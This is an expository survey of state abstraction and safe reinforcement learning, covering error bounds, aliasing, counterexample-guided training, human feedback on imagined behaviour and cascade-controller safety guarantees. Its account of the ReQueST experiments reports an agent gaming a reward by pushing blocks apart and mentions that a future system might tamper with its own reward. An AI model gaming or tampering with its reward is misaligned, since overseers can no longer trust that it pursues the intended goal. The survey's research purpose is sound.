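Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, ask how much reward an agent loses if it plans with merged states that are only nearly alike and then acts in the full environment. They give bounds for four kinds of approximate abstraction. If merged states have optimal action values within ε of each other, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². If instead their rewards and their probabilities of reaching each group are within ε, the loss is at most

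2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of full states. The other two kinds compare the relative sizes of action values.

A bound is uninformative once it exceeds the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the first bound is informative only when ε is below 0.025. In the delivery robot's building, which has 160,000 full states, the second is informative only when ε is below about 8 billionths, and no designer could measure probabilities that precisely.

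Abel and colleagues also tested the first kind of abstraction on five small problems. In one, with 100 states and random transitions, the agent's reward declined smoothly as ε grew. In a taxi problem with 626 states, the reward stayed level until ε passed roughly 0.02 and then dropped sharply, so a designer who tried only smaller values would not have seen the drop coming. They attribute the drop to the taxi having a single goal, delivering its passengers, and earning nothing once the abstraction merges states it must tell apart to reach that goal.

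Minefield, another of the five problems, shows that a reward curve can reveal little about accidents. The agent earned 0.2 for most moves, 1 for moving up from the top row, and nothing for moving onto a mine. The abstract policy kept nearly all of the optimal reward, but stepping on a mine usually reduced the reward by only 0.2, and Abel and colleagues did not report how many mines the agent stepped on.

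When accidents are rare, a small loss of average reward can hide a large increase in accidents. Suppose a robot earns 10 for each completed run and nothing for a run that ends in an accident. If it has an accident in 1 run in 1,000, its average reward is 9.99. If the rate rises to 1 in 100, it has ten times as many accidents, but its average reward falls by less than 1 per cent, to 9.90. If the riskier policy is also slightly faster and earns 10.1 per completed run, its average reward is 9.999, which is higher than the safer policy's. The problem is worse for rules that the robot must never break. According to *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, a mismatch between the reduced model and the full system makes cumulative costs worse gradually, but a policy that never leaves the safe region in the reduced model can still leave it in the full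 system.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Suppose the delivery robot's designers leave parcel weight out of the reduced state. When it passes the stairs, the robot falls with probability 0.01 if it is empty and 0.20 if it is loaded, because a heavy load lengthens its braking distance. The designers estimate the risk from training records in which the robot was empty on 90 per cent of its visits to the stairs:

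0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029.

The limit is 0.05, so the reduced environment allows the robot to pass. When loaded, it then runs four times the permitted risk.

More records with the same mix would not help, because 0.029 is the correct average for them. If the mix later changes and the robot is loaded on more than about 21 per cent of its visits, even its average risk exceeds the limit. An accuracy test on the training records could also mislead the designers, because the model's average error over those records is 0.034. The error is 0.019 for the empty robot and 0.171 for the loaded one, and Δ is the largest error, so the bound for a single pass is 0.171.

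A worst-case model uses the highest risk among the merged states, here 0.20, and forbids the robot to pass. This protects the loaded robot but also blocks the empty one, whose risk is only a fifth of the limit. If the only route to half the building runs past the stairs, the robot cannot deliver there. Abel and colleagues describe an early general version by Dean and colleagues, which uses ranges instead of single values and calculates bounds on what a policy can achieve. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) applies a similar one-sided rule to labels. Its abstraction may label a safe state unsafe, but it never labels an explored unsafe state safe.

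A worst-case model can also combine conditions that cannot occur together. Suppose the route includes a slippery ramp, where the empty robot has less grip and falls with probability 0.20, while the loaded one falls with probability 0.01. The true risk over the whole route is about 0.21 whether the robot is loaded or not. The worst-case model gives 0.36 because it treats the robot as loaded at the stairs and empty on the ramp. Keeping a variable for loaded or empty would remove both the danger and the excess caution, and would only double the number of reduced states from 4,000 to 8,000.

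### Planning for a limited amount of bad luck

A worst-case model is less restrictive if the designer can limit how often the worst case occurs. In *Provably sample-efficient RL with side information about latent dynamics*, Liu, Misra and colleagues (2022) study a robot that has a floor plan and a camera. The floor plan is an abstract, deterministic simulator that gives the exact result of every action. In the real building, an action usually has the result shown on the plan, but with probability at most η it has the result of some other action instead. They assume that η is below one half and that each camera image comes from only one position and heading, although the robot does not know which.

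Their algorithm, TASID, works as follows.

1. The robot plans on the floor plan, working backwards from the last step. It values each state at (1 − η) times the value of the best action plus η times the value of the worst.
2. In the real building, it learns to recognise which action actually took effect. For each step of the task in turn, it follows its policy up to that step, takes one random action, and records the images before and after. A classifier learns to predict the action from the two images.
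3. To find out where it is, the robot replays the recognised actions on the floor plan from its known starting point.
4. It takes the action that the plan from step 1 prescribes for that position.

The formula in step 1 makes the robot avoid places where a single slip does serious harm. Suppose η = 0.1, and on a short path beside lava the best action is worth 0.9 and the worst −1. The state's value is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.71. On a longer path away from the lava, the best action might be worth 0.8 and the worst 0.7, for a value of 0.79, so the robot takes the longer path.

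Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy earns within ε of what the cautious plan would earn if the robot always knew its position. The number of practice runs this requires grows in proportion to

H³|A|³ ln(|F|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²),

where H is the number of steps in a run, |A| the number of actions and |F| the number of classifiers the robot chooses from. The proof also assumes that one of these classifiers is close to correct. The number of states does not appear, because the robot only has to learn to tell a few actions apart and the floor plan supplies the rest. As η approaches one half, the number of runs grows without limit, because the intended action is no longer reliably the most likely one.

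One test of TASID used a simulated "combination lock", in which most actions lead to a dead end and misleading rewards draw the agent away from the best path. The policy that is best on the plan targets a reward of 10 but fails when actions sometimes go wrong, while the cautious policy targets a safer 9.5. Within 500,000 runs, TASID solved locks of up to 40 steps, while the best of four variants of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, solved locks of up to 20. In a grid world with lava, making the map ten times taller did not noticeably reduce TASID's performance.

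These results measure reward, where lava carries a penalty of −1 and there is no separate limit on accidents. TASID also takes a random action in the full environment in every practice run, and the lava experiments used 200,000 runs. These random actions are harmless in a simulated grid, but a physical robot would need some other protection while it learned to recognise its actions.

### When the next state depends on the past

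In Liu and colleagues' setting, an image always determines the robot's position. A projection that drops a variable can lose this property. Suppose the delivery robot always leaves the depot loaded and always returns empty. If the reduced state omits weight, a robot beside the stairs looks the same in both directions, but it falls with probability 0.20 on the way out and 0.01 on the way back. The current reduced state and action are no longer enough to predict what happens next, so the projected process is not Markov. This is called state aliasing, where different full states share one reduced state but behave differently.

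*Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) gives the example of a simple simulator that describes a two-legged robot by its position and velocity in the plane, while the real robot's state has 30 dimensions, including its joint positions. A robot that is walking steadily and one that has just turned sharply and is about to topple can have the same position and velocity, so the simulator treats them as the same state even though they need very different actions. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that if merged states differ in this way, no Markov decision process on the reduced states can be faithful to the original.

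How much a simplification disturbs learning depends on where the agent learns. If the designers give the reduced environment fixed transition probabilities, it is Markov by construction, and standard algorithms converge, but to the best policy for an imperfect model. If the agent instead acts in the full environment but records only reduced states, the usual guarantees for learning a model no longer apply, as Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) show in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, because those guarantees assume that the outcomes of repeated tries of an action are independent.

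Their counterexample has four states and one action. The reduced state A contains states 1 and 2. The agent moves to B with probability 0.6 from state 1 and 0.4 from state 2, and otherwise moves to C. It always returns from B to state 1 and from C to state 2. If it starts in state 1, its first move out of A leads to B with probability 0.6, and its second with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two moves were independent, both would lead to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52, or about 0.31. The true probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because the agent returns from B to state 1.

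Starre and colleagues restore the guarantee with an inequality for martingale differences, which may depend on earlier terms but average zero given everything that came before. After N tries, their bound on the probability that the learned model is off by more than ε shrinks in proportion to e^(−Nε²/8), compared with e^(−Nε²/2) for independent samples. The agent therefore needs roughly four times as many tries for the same guarantee. But the learned model approaches an average weighted by how often the agent acted from each full state. In the parcel example, the guarantee would cover only how accurately the designers had estimated that average, 0.029.

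They apply the result to R-MAX, an algorithm that treats every little-tried action as if it brought the highest possible reward, so that the agent goes and tries it. The number of steps it needs depends on the number of reduced states instead of full ones. In exchange, the guaranteed reward falls by up to

3(Tη_R + ½T(T − 1)η_T|S̄|),

where η_R and η_T are the largest differences in reward and in transition probability between merged states, T is the number of steps over which the agent plans, and |S̄| is the number of reduced states. With 4,000 reduced states, 200 steps and equal rewards, an η_T of one millionth gives a penalty of 239, which is more than the 200 that the agent could possibly earn. The analysis also assumes that every mistake is reversible. An algorithm that seeks out untried actions belongs in a simulator, or somewhere with no lasting harm to find.

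### Using memory to recover what the projection dropped

An agent can recover some of the missing information by remembering its past. For example, a delivery robot that remembers its last stop can tell whether it is loaded. In theory, the agent can keep a summary instead of its full history. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes approximate information states, which are summaries that predict rewards and future observations almost as well as the full history does. Such summaries come with approximate guarantees for planning and learning. For safety, the summary would also have to predict the safety cost.

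Designers may not know which variable they should have kept, so they need a way to detect aliasing. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) proposes estimating the value of each state in two ways that differ in how much weight they give to rewards observed later versus the estimated value of the next state. In a Markov environment the two estimates agree, so a gap between them is evidence of aliasing. Training an agent's memory to shrink the gap improved the agent's performance on a set of large tasks with hidden information. The test can miss some cases, because the gap is zero in one class of problems with hidden information.

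Deng and colleagues use memory to correct the simulator itself. Their method, ASTRA, starts from recorded runs of the real robot. For each recorded step, they set the simple simulator to the projected state, apply the same action, and compare the simulator's next state with the real one. A neural network with memory learns to use the history of projected states and actions to correct the difference. It also learns to predict the reward and its own next summary of the history. The policy then trains in the corrected simulator and takes this summary as its input.

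Deng and colleagues tested ASTRA on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, which had to walk through a maze without hitting the walls. The simulator treated the robot as a point moving in the plane. Policies trained in the uncorrected simulator succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts. An earlier method, which also corrects the simulator from history but learns only to predict the next state, reached 53 per cent, and ASTRA reached 73 per cent. In successful runs, ASTRA's policies walked 12.3 metres on average, compared with 10.9 for those trained in the uncorrected simulator. Deng and colleagues attribute the longer paths to wider, more cautious turns, which the policies learned because the corrected simulator reflects how the robot really walks. On a second task, kicking a ball into a goal, success rose from 7 to 56 per cent. These figures are averages over three training runs.

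Memory works less well when the projection drops too much. In a simulated walking task, Deng and colleagues compared three reduced models of a humanoid. With the crudest model, which left out the arms and torso, the humanoid fell within 63 time steps under policies from the uncorrected simulator. ASTRA kept the humanoid upright longest among the simulator-based methods, but restoring the full body to the model helped every method. They conclude that keeping essential information in the abstraction helps transfer most, and they leave open how to tell in advance when an abstraction omits too much.

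A more realistic simulator does not always produce a better policy. In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (2025), also from Hanna's group, robots learned soccer in a deliberately crude simulator. In one test on physical robots, the full method succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts. A version that gave the simulated robots a realistic size succeeded in 20 per cent, and one that removed random noise from the ball in 10 per cent. Added realism helped only when it did not make learning harder. A smaller Δ limits how much a given policy's behaviour can change on transfer, but it does not ensure that the agent finds a good policy.

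ASTRA's corrections also depend on data from the environment where mistakes matter. For the simulated mazes, Deng and colleagues recorded 200 runs of about 500 steps each under a random policy. Results improved steeply up to about 150 runs, but doubling to 300 raised the success rate by less than 10 per cent. The humanoid fell over at once under a random policy, so they recorded a partly trained policy instead. For the kicking task, they collected another 200 runs with a random policy, but a robot beside a staircase could not safely follow such a policy.

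## Building the simplified environment from the agent's own experience

The methods described so far assume that someone supplies a simplified world, or at least a list of variables to build one from. In unfamiliar surroundings, people may not know where the dangers are or what they depend on. A program can still build a simplified environment from a record of what the agent has done, but that record may contain only the dangers the agent has already met.

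*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) presents a method for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. The designer sets a limit λ on the probability that a run reaches an unsafe state. The agent explores the full environment until it appears to exceed the limit, trains for a while in small simulations built from its own failures, then resumes exploring.

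### From accidents to a small model

The method repeats seven steps.

1. Explore. The agent acts in the full environment with an ordinary learning algorithm, while a program records every step. A run ends if the agent enters an unsafe state. At the start, the program treats the whole environment as safe.
2. Draw boxes. The program looks for the smallest set of boxes that covers every unsafe state the agent has visited. On a floor plan, a box is a rectangle, such as all positions 3 to 5 metres east and 1 to 2 metres north of the entrance. The boxes may also take in a few safe states, up to a chosen share of those visited. The edges of the boxes divide the environment into abstract states.
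3. Merge neighbours. The program estimates the transition probabilities between abstract states from the recorded steps. It merges two adjacent states if both are safe or both are unsafe and, for every action, their probabilities of moving to each group differ by no more than a small tolerance. Far from danger, most neighbours are alike and merge into large regions. Near danger, one step can change the outcome, so the states there stay small.
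4. Watch the violation rate. After each real run, a statistical test updates an estimate of the probability that a run ends in an unsafe state. In the main experiments, real exploration stopped once this probability was more likely than not to be above λ. Ji and Filieri required at least 50 runs first, so that a few unlucky ones would not trigger the test. If λ is 0.2 and all violation probabilities are equally plausible at the start, ten violations in 50 runs are enough.
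5. Extract a counterexample. In verification, a counterexample is evidence that a system breaks a requirement. Here it is the smallest part of the reduced model in which some policy reaches an unsafe state with probability above λ. If a robot's brakes fail 30 per cent of the time at the top of a staircase, the counterexample might contain only the depot, the corridor, the top step and the fall. The program favours counterexamples made of actions that the agent currently values highly, because the agent is most likely to repeat those. It then finds others by ruling out some of the actions it has already used.
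6. Train inside it. The counterexample fixes one action in each of its states, so the agent replays a failure instead of choosing freely. For each simulated move, the program picks a recorded real step between the same two abstract states, and the agent learns from that step as if it had just happened. Reaching the unsafe state brings a penalty, which also lowers the estimated values of the actions that led there.
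7. Return. The agent resumes exploring the full environment, and the test starts afresh. The agent can still take any action, but it chooses the penalised ones less often.

Ji and Filieri tested the method in four simulated environments. In DiscreteGrid, the agent must visit two goals in order while avoiding unsafe cells, and 15 per cent of its moves go in a random direction. HybridGrid has the same layout, but with continuous positions and moves of varying length. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses an icy grid with holes and slides sideways on two moves out of three. MarsRover uses terrain from Melas Chasma, a canyon on Mars, where the unsafe regions have shapes that boxes cannot match exactly.

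The baseline was Q-learning for DiscreteGrid and FrozenLake, and a deep Q-network for the two continuous environments. A deep Q-network is a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. The safe rate is the share of exploration runs that avoided unsafe states.

| Environment | Full states | Abstract states | Limit λ | Safe rate: baseline | Safe rate: with counterexamples | Reward: baseline | Reward: with counterexamples |
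|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 3,200 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.924 | 0.99 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.339 | 0.443 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| HybridGrid | infinite | 41 | 0.2 | 0.548 | 0.687 | 0.753 | 0.78 |
| MarsRover | infinite | 149 | 0.2 | 0.681 | 0.775 | 0.947 | 0.86 |

The safe rate rose in all four environments. The reward also rose in three, but fell by about 9 per cent in MarsRover. Ji and Filieri suggest that safer exploration may be less speculative and therefore slower to find the best policy.

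The paper describes the method as reducing safety violations by an average of 40.3 per cent, but that figure is the average relative rise in the safe rate. The safe rate rose by 91 per cent in DiscreteGrid, 31 in FrozenLake, 25 in HybridGrid and 14 in MarsRover. DiscreteGrid dominates the average because its baseline safe rate was so low. Its violation rate fell from 0.701 to 0.428, a reduction of 39 per cent. Violations fell by 16, 31 and 29 per cent in the other three environments, so the average reduction was about 29 per cent, which is the more useful figure for anyone who bears the consequences of accidents.

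Even with the method, the violation rate over training was above the limit λ in every environment. In DiscreteGrid it was more than twice the limit, although the agent needed no more simulated training after the first 1,000 runs. Most violations happened early, before the model contained enough of the dangers to help.

The method's main limitation is that a cliff the agent has never fallen off counts as safe ground, so the first accident of each kind always happens in the full environment. Ji and Filieri prove that if some policy earns the highest reward and stays within the limit, the agent eventually converges to such a policy. But the proof requires the agent to visit every reachable state, including every unsafe one. In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, agents that meet a similar requirement end up destroyed or incapacitated. The method therefore suits accidents that do some harm but can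 be repeated, such as a small drone flying into a net.

### Splitting states that give false alarms

When the agent finds an unsafe state in a region that the model classifies as safe, Ji and Filieri's program splits the region. Splitting a misclassified region, or abstract state, is called abstraction refinement. Engineers more often use it to remove false alarms.

Suppose a designer wants to prove that a robot's trained controller never drives down the stairs. The robot enters a corridor at position 1 and turns into an office at position 4. The stairs begin just after position 10. The controller would drive forward and fall if the robot were at position 10, but the robot never gets that far. A coarse model merges all ten positions into a single state, "corridor". Driving forward from somewhere in that state leads to the stairs, so the check returns a counterexample in which the robot enters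 the corridor, drives forward and falls. This counterexample is false because the robot always turns into the office first. Splitting the corridor between positions 4 and 5 removes the counterexample, since the robot never passes from the first part to the second. The rest of the building can stay merged.

The designer generally starts with a coarse model that merges states and allows every move possible from any of them. If the model contains no path to danger, neither does the full environment. If there is a path, the designer checks whether the real system could follow it. If it could, the controller is unsafe. Otherwise, the designer uses the false path to find which merged state to split.

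In the corridor, the path to the stairs is physically possible, and only the controller's decisions rule it out. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated refinement for neural networks in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, including the refinement needed to remove false alarms of this kind. Their approach was the only one in their experiments that proved policies safe.

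Refinement can also take place during training. Zhang's *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes a method in which the neural network receives only the abstract state and therefore takes the same action everywhere inside it. A verification program can then treat the network as a black box, because it needs only the network's action for each abstract state and the equations that govern how the system moves. If the check fails, the method splits the abstract states in the counterexample and continues training, repeating this process until the policy meets every requirement.

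Large abstract states make the policy less sensitive to noise, because a slightly wrong sensor reading usually falls in the same abstract state as the right one. But a robot that treats the whole corridor as one state cannot drive forward at position 1 and turn at position 4. Smaller states allow better policies, but there can be too many of them to check. Zhang names systems with many variables as an open practical problem.

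Other methods use counterexamples without splitting states. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) adds points near each counterexample to the training data and retrains the controller until the verification program finds no more counterexamples. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which also verifies during training, needed fewer training steps than the tool from Zhang's group on most tasks. On one task, keeping a pendulum upright, it allowed more violations during training to reach a final policy that satisfied the requirement. This trade-off is reasonable in a simulator, but it shows that a proof about the final policy does not make the training safe.

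These proofs also depend on an accurate model of how the system moves. Without one, a program can search for counterexamples in a learned model. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) runs the current policy forward in a learned world model and treats any simulated run whose safety cost passes a threshold as a counterexample. It then changes the policy update so that the agent is not encouraged to repeat the unsafe behaviour, even if it earned a high reward. This search can find only failures that the world model can predict.

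### Asking people to judge imagined behaviour

People often recognise a danger that an agent has never met. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this knowledge in ReQueST, a method developed at the University of California, Berkeley, and DeepMind. Ji and Filieri's agent learns how the environment behaves together with which parts of it are dangerous. ReQueST separates the two by learning a simulator of the environment and having people identify the dangers by judging imagined behaviour.

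The simulator is a neural network trained on recorded runs. ReQueST uses it to generate four kinds of imagined behaviour:

- behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, because a person's answer is then most informative
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes cases where the reward model wrongly approves of something
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger
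- behaviour unlike anything the person has judged before

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model learns to predict the labels. When the person is satisfied with the predictions, the agent starts acting in the full environment. It plans by simulating the consequences of possible actions and choosing those with the highest predicted reward.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that give the correct labels. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. It started in the corner near the goal during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. In two comparison methods, the user labelled only behaviour that had occurred in the training environment. These methods never learned about the trap, and their agents failed in 75 per cent of tests. ReQueST's reward model recognised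 every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. However, the agent did not always finish the task, and its success rate varied between about 60 and 80 per cent (Leike and Reddy, 2019, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*).

Dangerous states were easy to imagine in this task because each state was a pair of coordinates. ReQueST could generate queries about any point on the map, including points the simulator would not have predicted the agent could reach. In a car-racing game, where each state was an image, the method worked best when it kept to behaviour that was possible according to the simulator. The simulators in these experiments also learned from random actions, which could themselves have led the agent into danger. Reddy and colleagues suggested using safe demonstrations by experts instead.

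In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this with real people. In their main task, an agent on a platform had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the platform for a total of 160 hours. They were told to go everywhere and do as many different things as possible without falling. The researchers trained the simulator on the recordings, which came to about 10 million frames. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching clips of imagined behaviour and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. They were told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to the edge.

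The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. When its penalty for falling was raised from 1 to 5 or 10, the algorithm failed to learn the task. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by the contractors.

In a second task, the distance between two blocks indicated the reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard algorithm learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and mostly ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent was the only one that could do the task, because its reward came from people's judgements and did not depend on the blocks.

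The simulator Rahtz and colleagues used was not accurate enough to show whether the finished agent would be safe, since long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. They therefore chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" environment, which was itself a simulation. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world application. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for a run that lasted 15 seconds in the environment.

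ReQueST alternates between generating behaviour, asking for labels and retraining, so a person has to stay available throughout. Later work has tried to reduce the demands on people. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a person drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, including off the road, then compares pairs of clips from those drives and gives a reason for each choice.

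The reasons let the reward model treat danger differently from other faults. The model assumes that a person prefers the first clip with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. Suppose the training target is 0.75 when the person prefers the first clip for an ordinary reason, and 1 when the second clip is unsafe. The model matches the first target when R₁ exceeds R₂ by ln 3, or about 1.1. It could match the second only with an infinite gap, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. In tests with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that such reasons could make the final agent significantly safer, sometimes at the expense of performance or of other aspects of safety.

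### Dangers missing from the recordings

A simulator trained only on safe runs has no examples of accidents. To see whether this mattered, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new simulator and collected new judgements. The agent's safety did not change significantly. The contractors had often walked near the edge, so the simulator could still show the edge and people could mark it as dangerous.

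This method works only if there are visible signs of danger before the harm occurs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. Nothing looks wrong until the grippers open, and then it is too late. The robot might practise with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator's predictions carry over to porcelain. The method also depends on people recognising the danger when they see it, and they may not if a future system finds subtle ways to tamper with its own reward.

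Safe recordings can make a dangerous situation look harmless. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose operators step in whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded state is safe, but without the operators, the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle whatever action it took. An algorithm that learns from these recordings may treat that state as acceptable.

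The PROCO method fills the gap with a written description of the danger. A language model turns the description into a cost function, a piece of code that labels states as safe or unsafe. The model is instructed to be cautious and label states close to danger as unsafe too. If the designers have a few real examples of unsafe states, at most 100, the function must recognise all of them. The share of safe recordings it labels as unsafe must also be neither too large nor too small. PROCO then starts from recorded states and predicts what happens next with a learned model of the system's motion. It keeps the simulated runs that end in danger and uses them to work out which earlier states already made danger unavoidable.

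The cautious labels also limit the effect of errors in the learned model. When more states are labelled unsafe, the model needs to predict fewer steps from a doomed state to reach the first unsafe one, so less error accumulates. In simulated tasks with recordings that contained few or no violations, Xue and colleagues found that several existing algorithms learned policies that committed fewer violations when PROCO was added.

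PROCO doesn't require an accident, but someone still has to know about the danger and describe it. If the description mentions collisions but not wet floors, the robot will learn nothing about slipping, however many crashes PROCO simulates.

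## Running a policy from the reduced model through a low-level controller

Engineers who know a machine's physics can define a reduced environment without waiting to learn it from accidents. For a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, they might keep position and velocity and leave out how the aircraft tilts. An agent trained in this environment chooses a tilt at each step, as if the aircraft could reach any angle instantly. A real quadrotor can only tilt gradually, by running some rotors faster than others. The most direct way to transfer the policy is to treat each chosen tilt as a target and have a conventional controller adjust the rotors until the aircraft reaches it.

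*Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) describes this arrangement for machines in general. At every step, the policy turns the reduced state into a command. A tracking controller then turns that command into an input for the motors, also using the variables that φ drops.

### Outer and inner states

In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain ask how much safety survives this kind of transfer. They study cascade systems, in which one part of the state influences the rest but the rest does not influence it back. They call the influencing part the inner state, X, and the remainder the outer state, S. For a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, X is the tilt θ and the rate at which it changes, and S is the position and velocity. With thrust F, mass m and gravity g, the aircraft's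 acceleration is

(F/m) sin θ horizontally, and (F/m) cos θ − g vertically.

Tilting changes how the aircraft moves, while in this model its position and velocity have no effect on how it tilts.

The reduced model uses the same two formulas with the commanded tilt θ* in place of the actual tilt, which cuts the state from six numbers to four. The ancestor construction would not have allowed this reduction, because if safety depends on position, then velocity and tilt are both ancestors of the safety cost. Rabiei and colleagues can drop tilt from the state only because they turn it into an action, and the low-level controller then has to make the actual tilt follow θ*.

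The agent trains on a CMDP in which each step outside the safe region has a safety cost of 1, and the expected number of such steps in a run of T steps must not exceed δ. A run with an accident contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of an accident is also at most δ. The probability must be lower still if accidents last several steps. For example, if an aircraft that leaves the safe region stays outside for 50 steps, a δ of 0.025 allows an accident in at most 1 run in 2,000.

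The safe region covers only the outer state. A designer can cap the tilt the policy commands, but the actual tilt may still overshoot the cap, and the low-level controller must prevent that.

### How much safety the controller preserves

Let the tracking error eₜ be the average distance between the actual inner state and the commanded one at step t. The guarantee depends on four quantities besides δ and the initial error e₀:

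- α and β describe the controller. The tracking error at each step is at most α times the previous error plus β times the expected change in the command. So α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of an old error that remains after one step, and β is the error that each unit of change in the command adds.
- D is an upper limit on the expected total change in the command over a run.
- L measures how sensitive the outer motion is to the inner state. If two tilts differ by z, the resulting distributions of the next outer state have a total variation distance of at most Lz.

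Rabiei and colleagues also assume that both systems start from the same distribution of outer states, and that the outer state would move with the same probabilities in both if the actual tilt equalled the commanded one. They then prove that the full system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

The proof adds up the tracking errors. At step t, the two systems' distributions of the next outer state differ by at most Leₜ. These differences accumulate over a run, as the per-step error Δ does, so the transfer can raise the probability of an accident by at most L(e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + …). The initial error shrinks to αe₀, then α²e₀, and so on, contributing at most e₀/(1 − α) to the sum of errors. Each change in the command adds an error that shrinks in the same way, and together these contribute at most βD/(1 − α).

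Suppose that δ = 0.025, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0, β = 0.2 and D = 1. If the controller halves its error at each step (α = 0.5), the guarantee is 1 − 0.025 − 0.04 = 0.935. If 90 per cent of the error remains after each step (α = 0.9), the guarantee drops to 1 − 0.025 − 0.2 = 0.775. With the first controller, training under a stricter limit of δ = 0.01 raises the guarantee to 0.95. With the second, the guarantee would be only 0.8 even if the policy never had an accident in the reduced model.

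A β of 0.2 is optimistic. If the aircraft has exactly the commanded tilt and the command jumps by one degree, the error is one degree before the rotors can respond, so a controller that cannot anticipate its commands has a β of at least 1. *Transfer Learning for a Class of Cascade Dynamical Systems*, an earlier paper by the same researchers about loss of reward, works out a simple case in which the aircraft turns towards the target at a rate proportional to the error. In that case, β is exactly 1 and α is e^(−KΔt), where K is the controller's gain, or strength of response, and Δt is the step length. With steps of 0.05 seconds, an α of 0.5 requires a gain of about 14, and an α of 0.9 requires a gain of about 2. Raising β to 1 in the example lowers the first guarantee to 0.775 and the second to below zero, where it guarantees nothing.

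Unlike TΔ, this bound does not contain the number of steps, but the length of a run can still affect it through D. A policy that settles on a steady tilt stops adding to D, while one that keeps adjusting the tilt by 0.01 at every step adds 1 to D every 100 steps.

The tracking condition must also hold for every command the policy gives, but motors have limits. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models*, address this for a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom. Whether the robot hits an obstacle depends on three variables, two for its position and one for its heading. Its walking controller can follow speed and turning-rate commands only up to a maximum, so they look for safe commands within those limits. Their method doesn't involve learning, but a learned policy needs the same restriction.

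L is harder to interpret because it depends on how random the outer motion is. Rabiei and colleagues point out that with Gaussian noise, the total variation distance is at most proportional to the distance between the average outcomes. Halving the noise doubles the constant of proportionality, and therefore L. Without noise, two slightly different tilts lead with certainty to two different next states, so the total variation distance is 1 however small the difference in tilt, and no finite L exists. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most predictable machines, because in their case total variation distance treats a difference of a millimetre much the same as one of a metre.

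Measuring the distance between the two systems' paths avoids this problem. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024), which also involves no learning, relates the two models through simulation functions, which bound how far the full system's outputs can drift from the reduced system's. If an aircraft always stays within 10 centimetres of the path the reduced model predicts, it is safe as long as that path keeps more than 10 centimetres from every obstacle. The method carries a safety guarantee over to the full model, and the researchers demonstrated it on a physical hopping robot.

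### An independence assumption in the proof

To compare the two systems one step at a time, Rabiei and colleagues need the probability of each next outer state given the current outer state, thrust and command, but not the tilt. In their equation 14, they average over the aircraft's possible tilts, weighting each by its overall probability at that time, P(Xₜ). The correct weight is the tilt's probability given the outer state, the thrust, the command and everything that happened before, because all of these carry information about the tilt. The two weights agree only if the tilt is independent of the rest.

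An appendix to the earlier paper acknowledges part of this, noting that one step requires the actual tilt to be independent of the commanded tilt. This requirement is odd because the controller's purpose is to make the actual tilt follow the commanded tilt.

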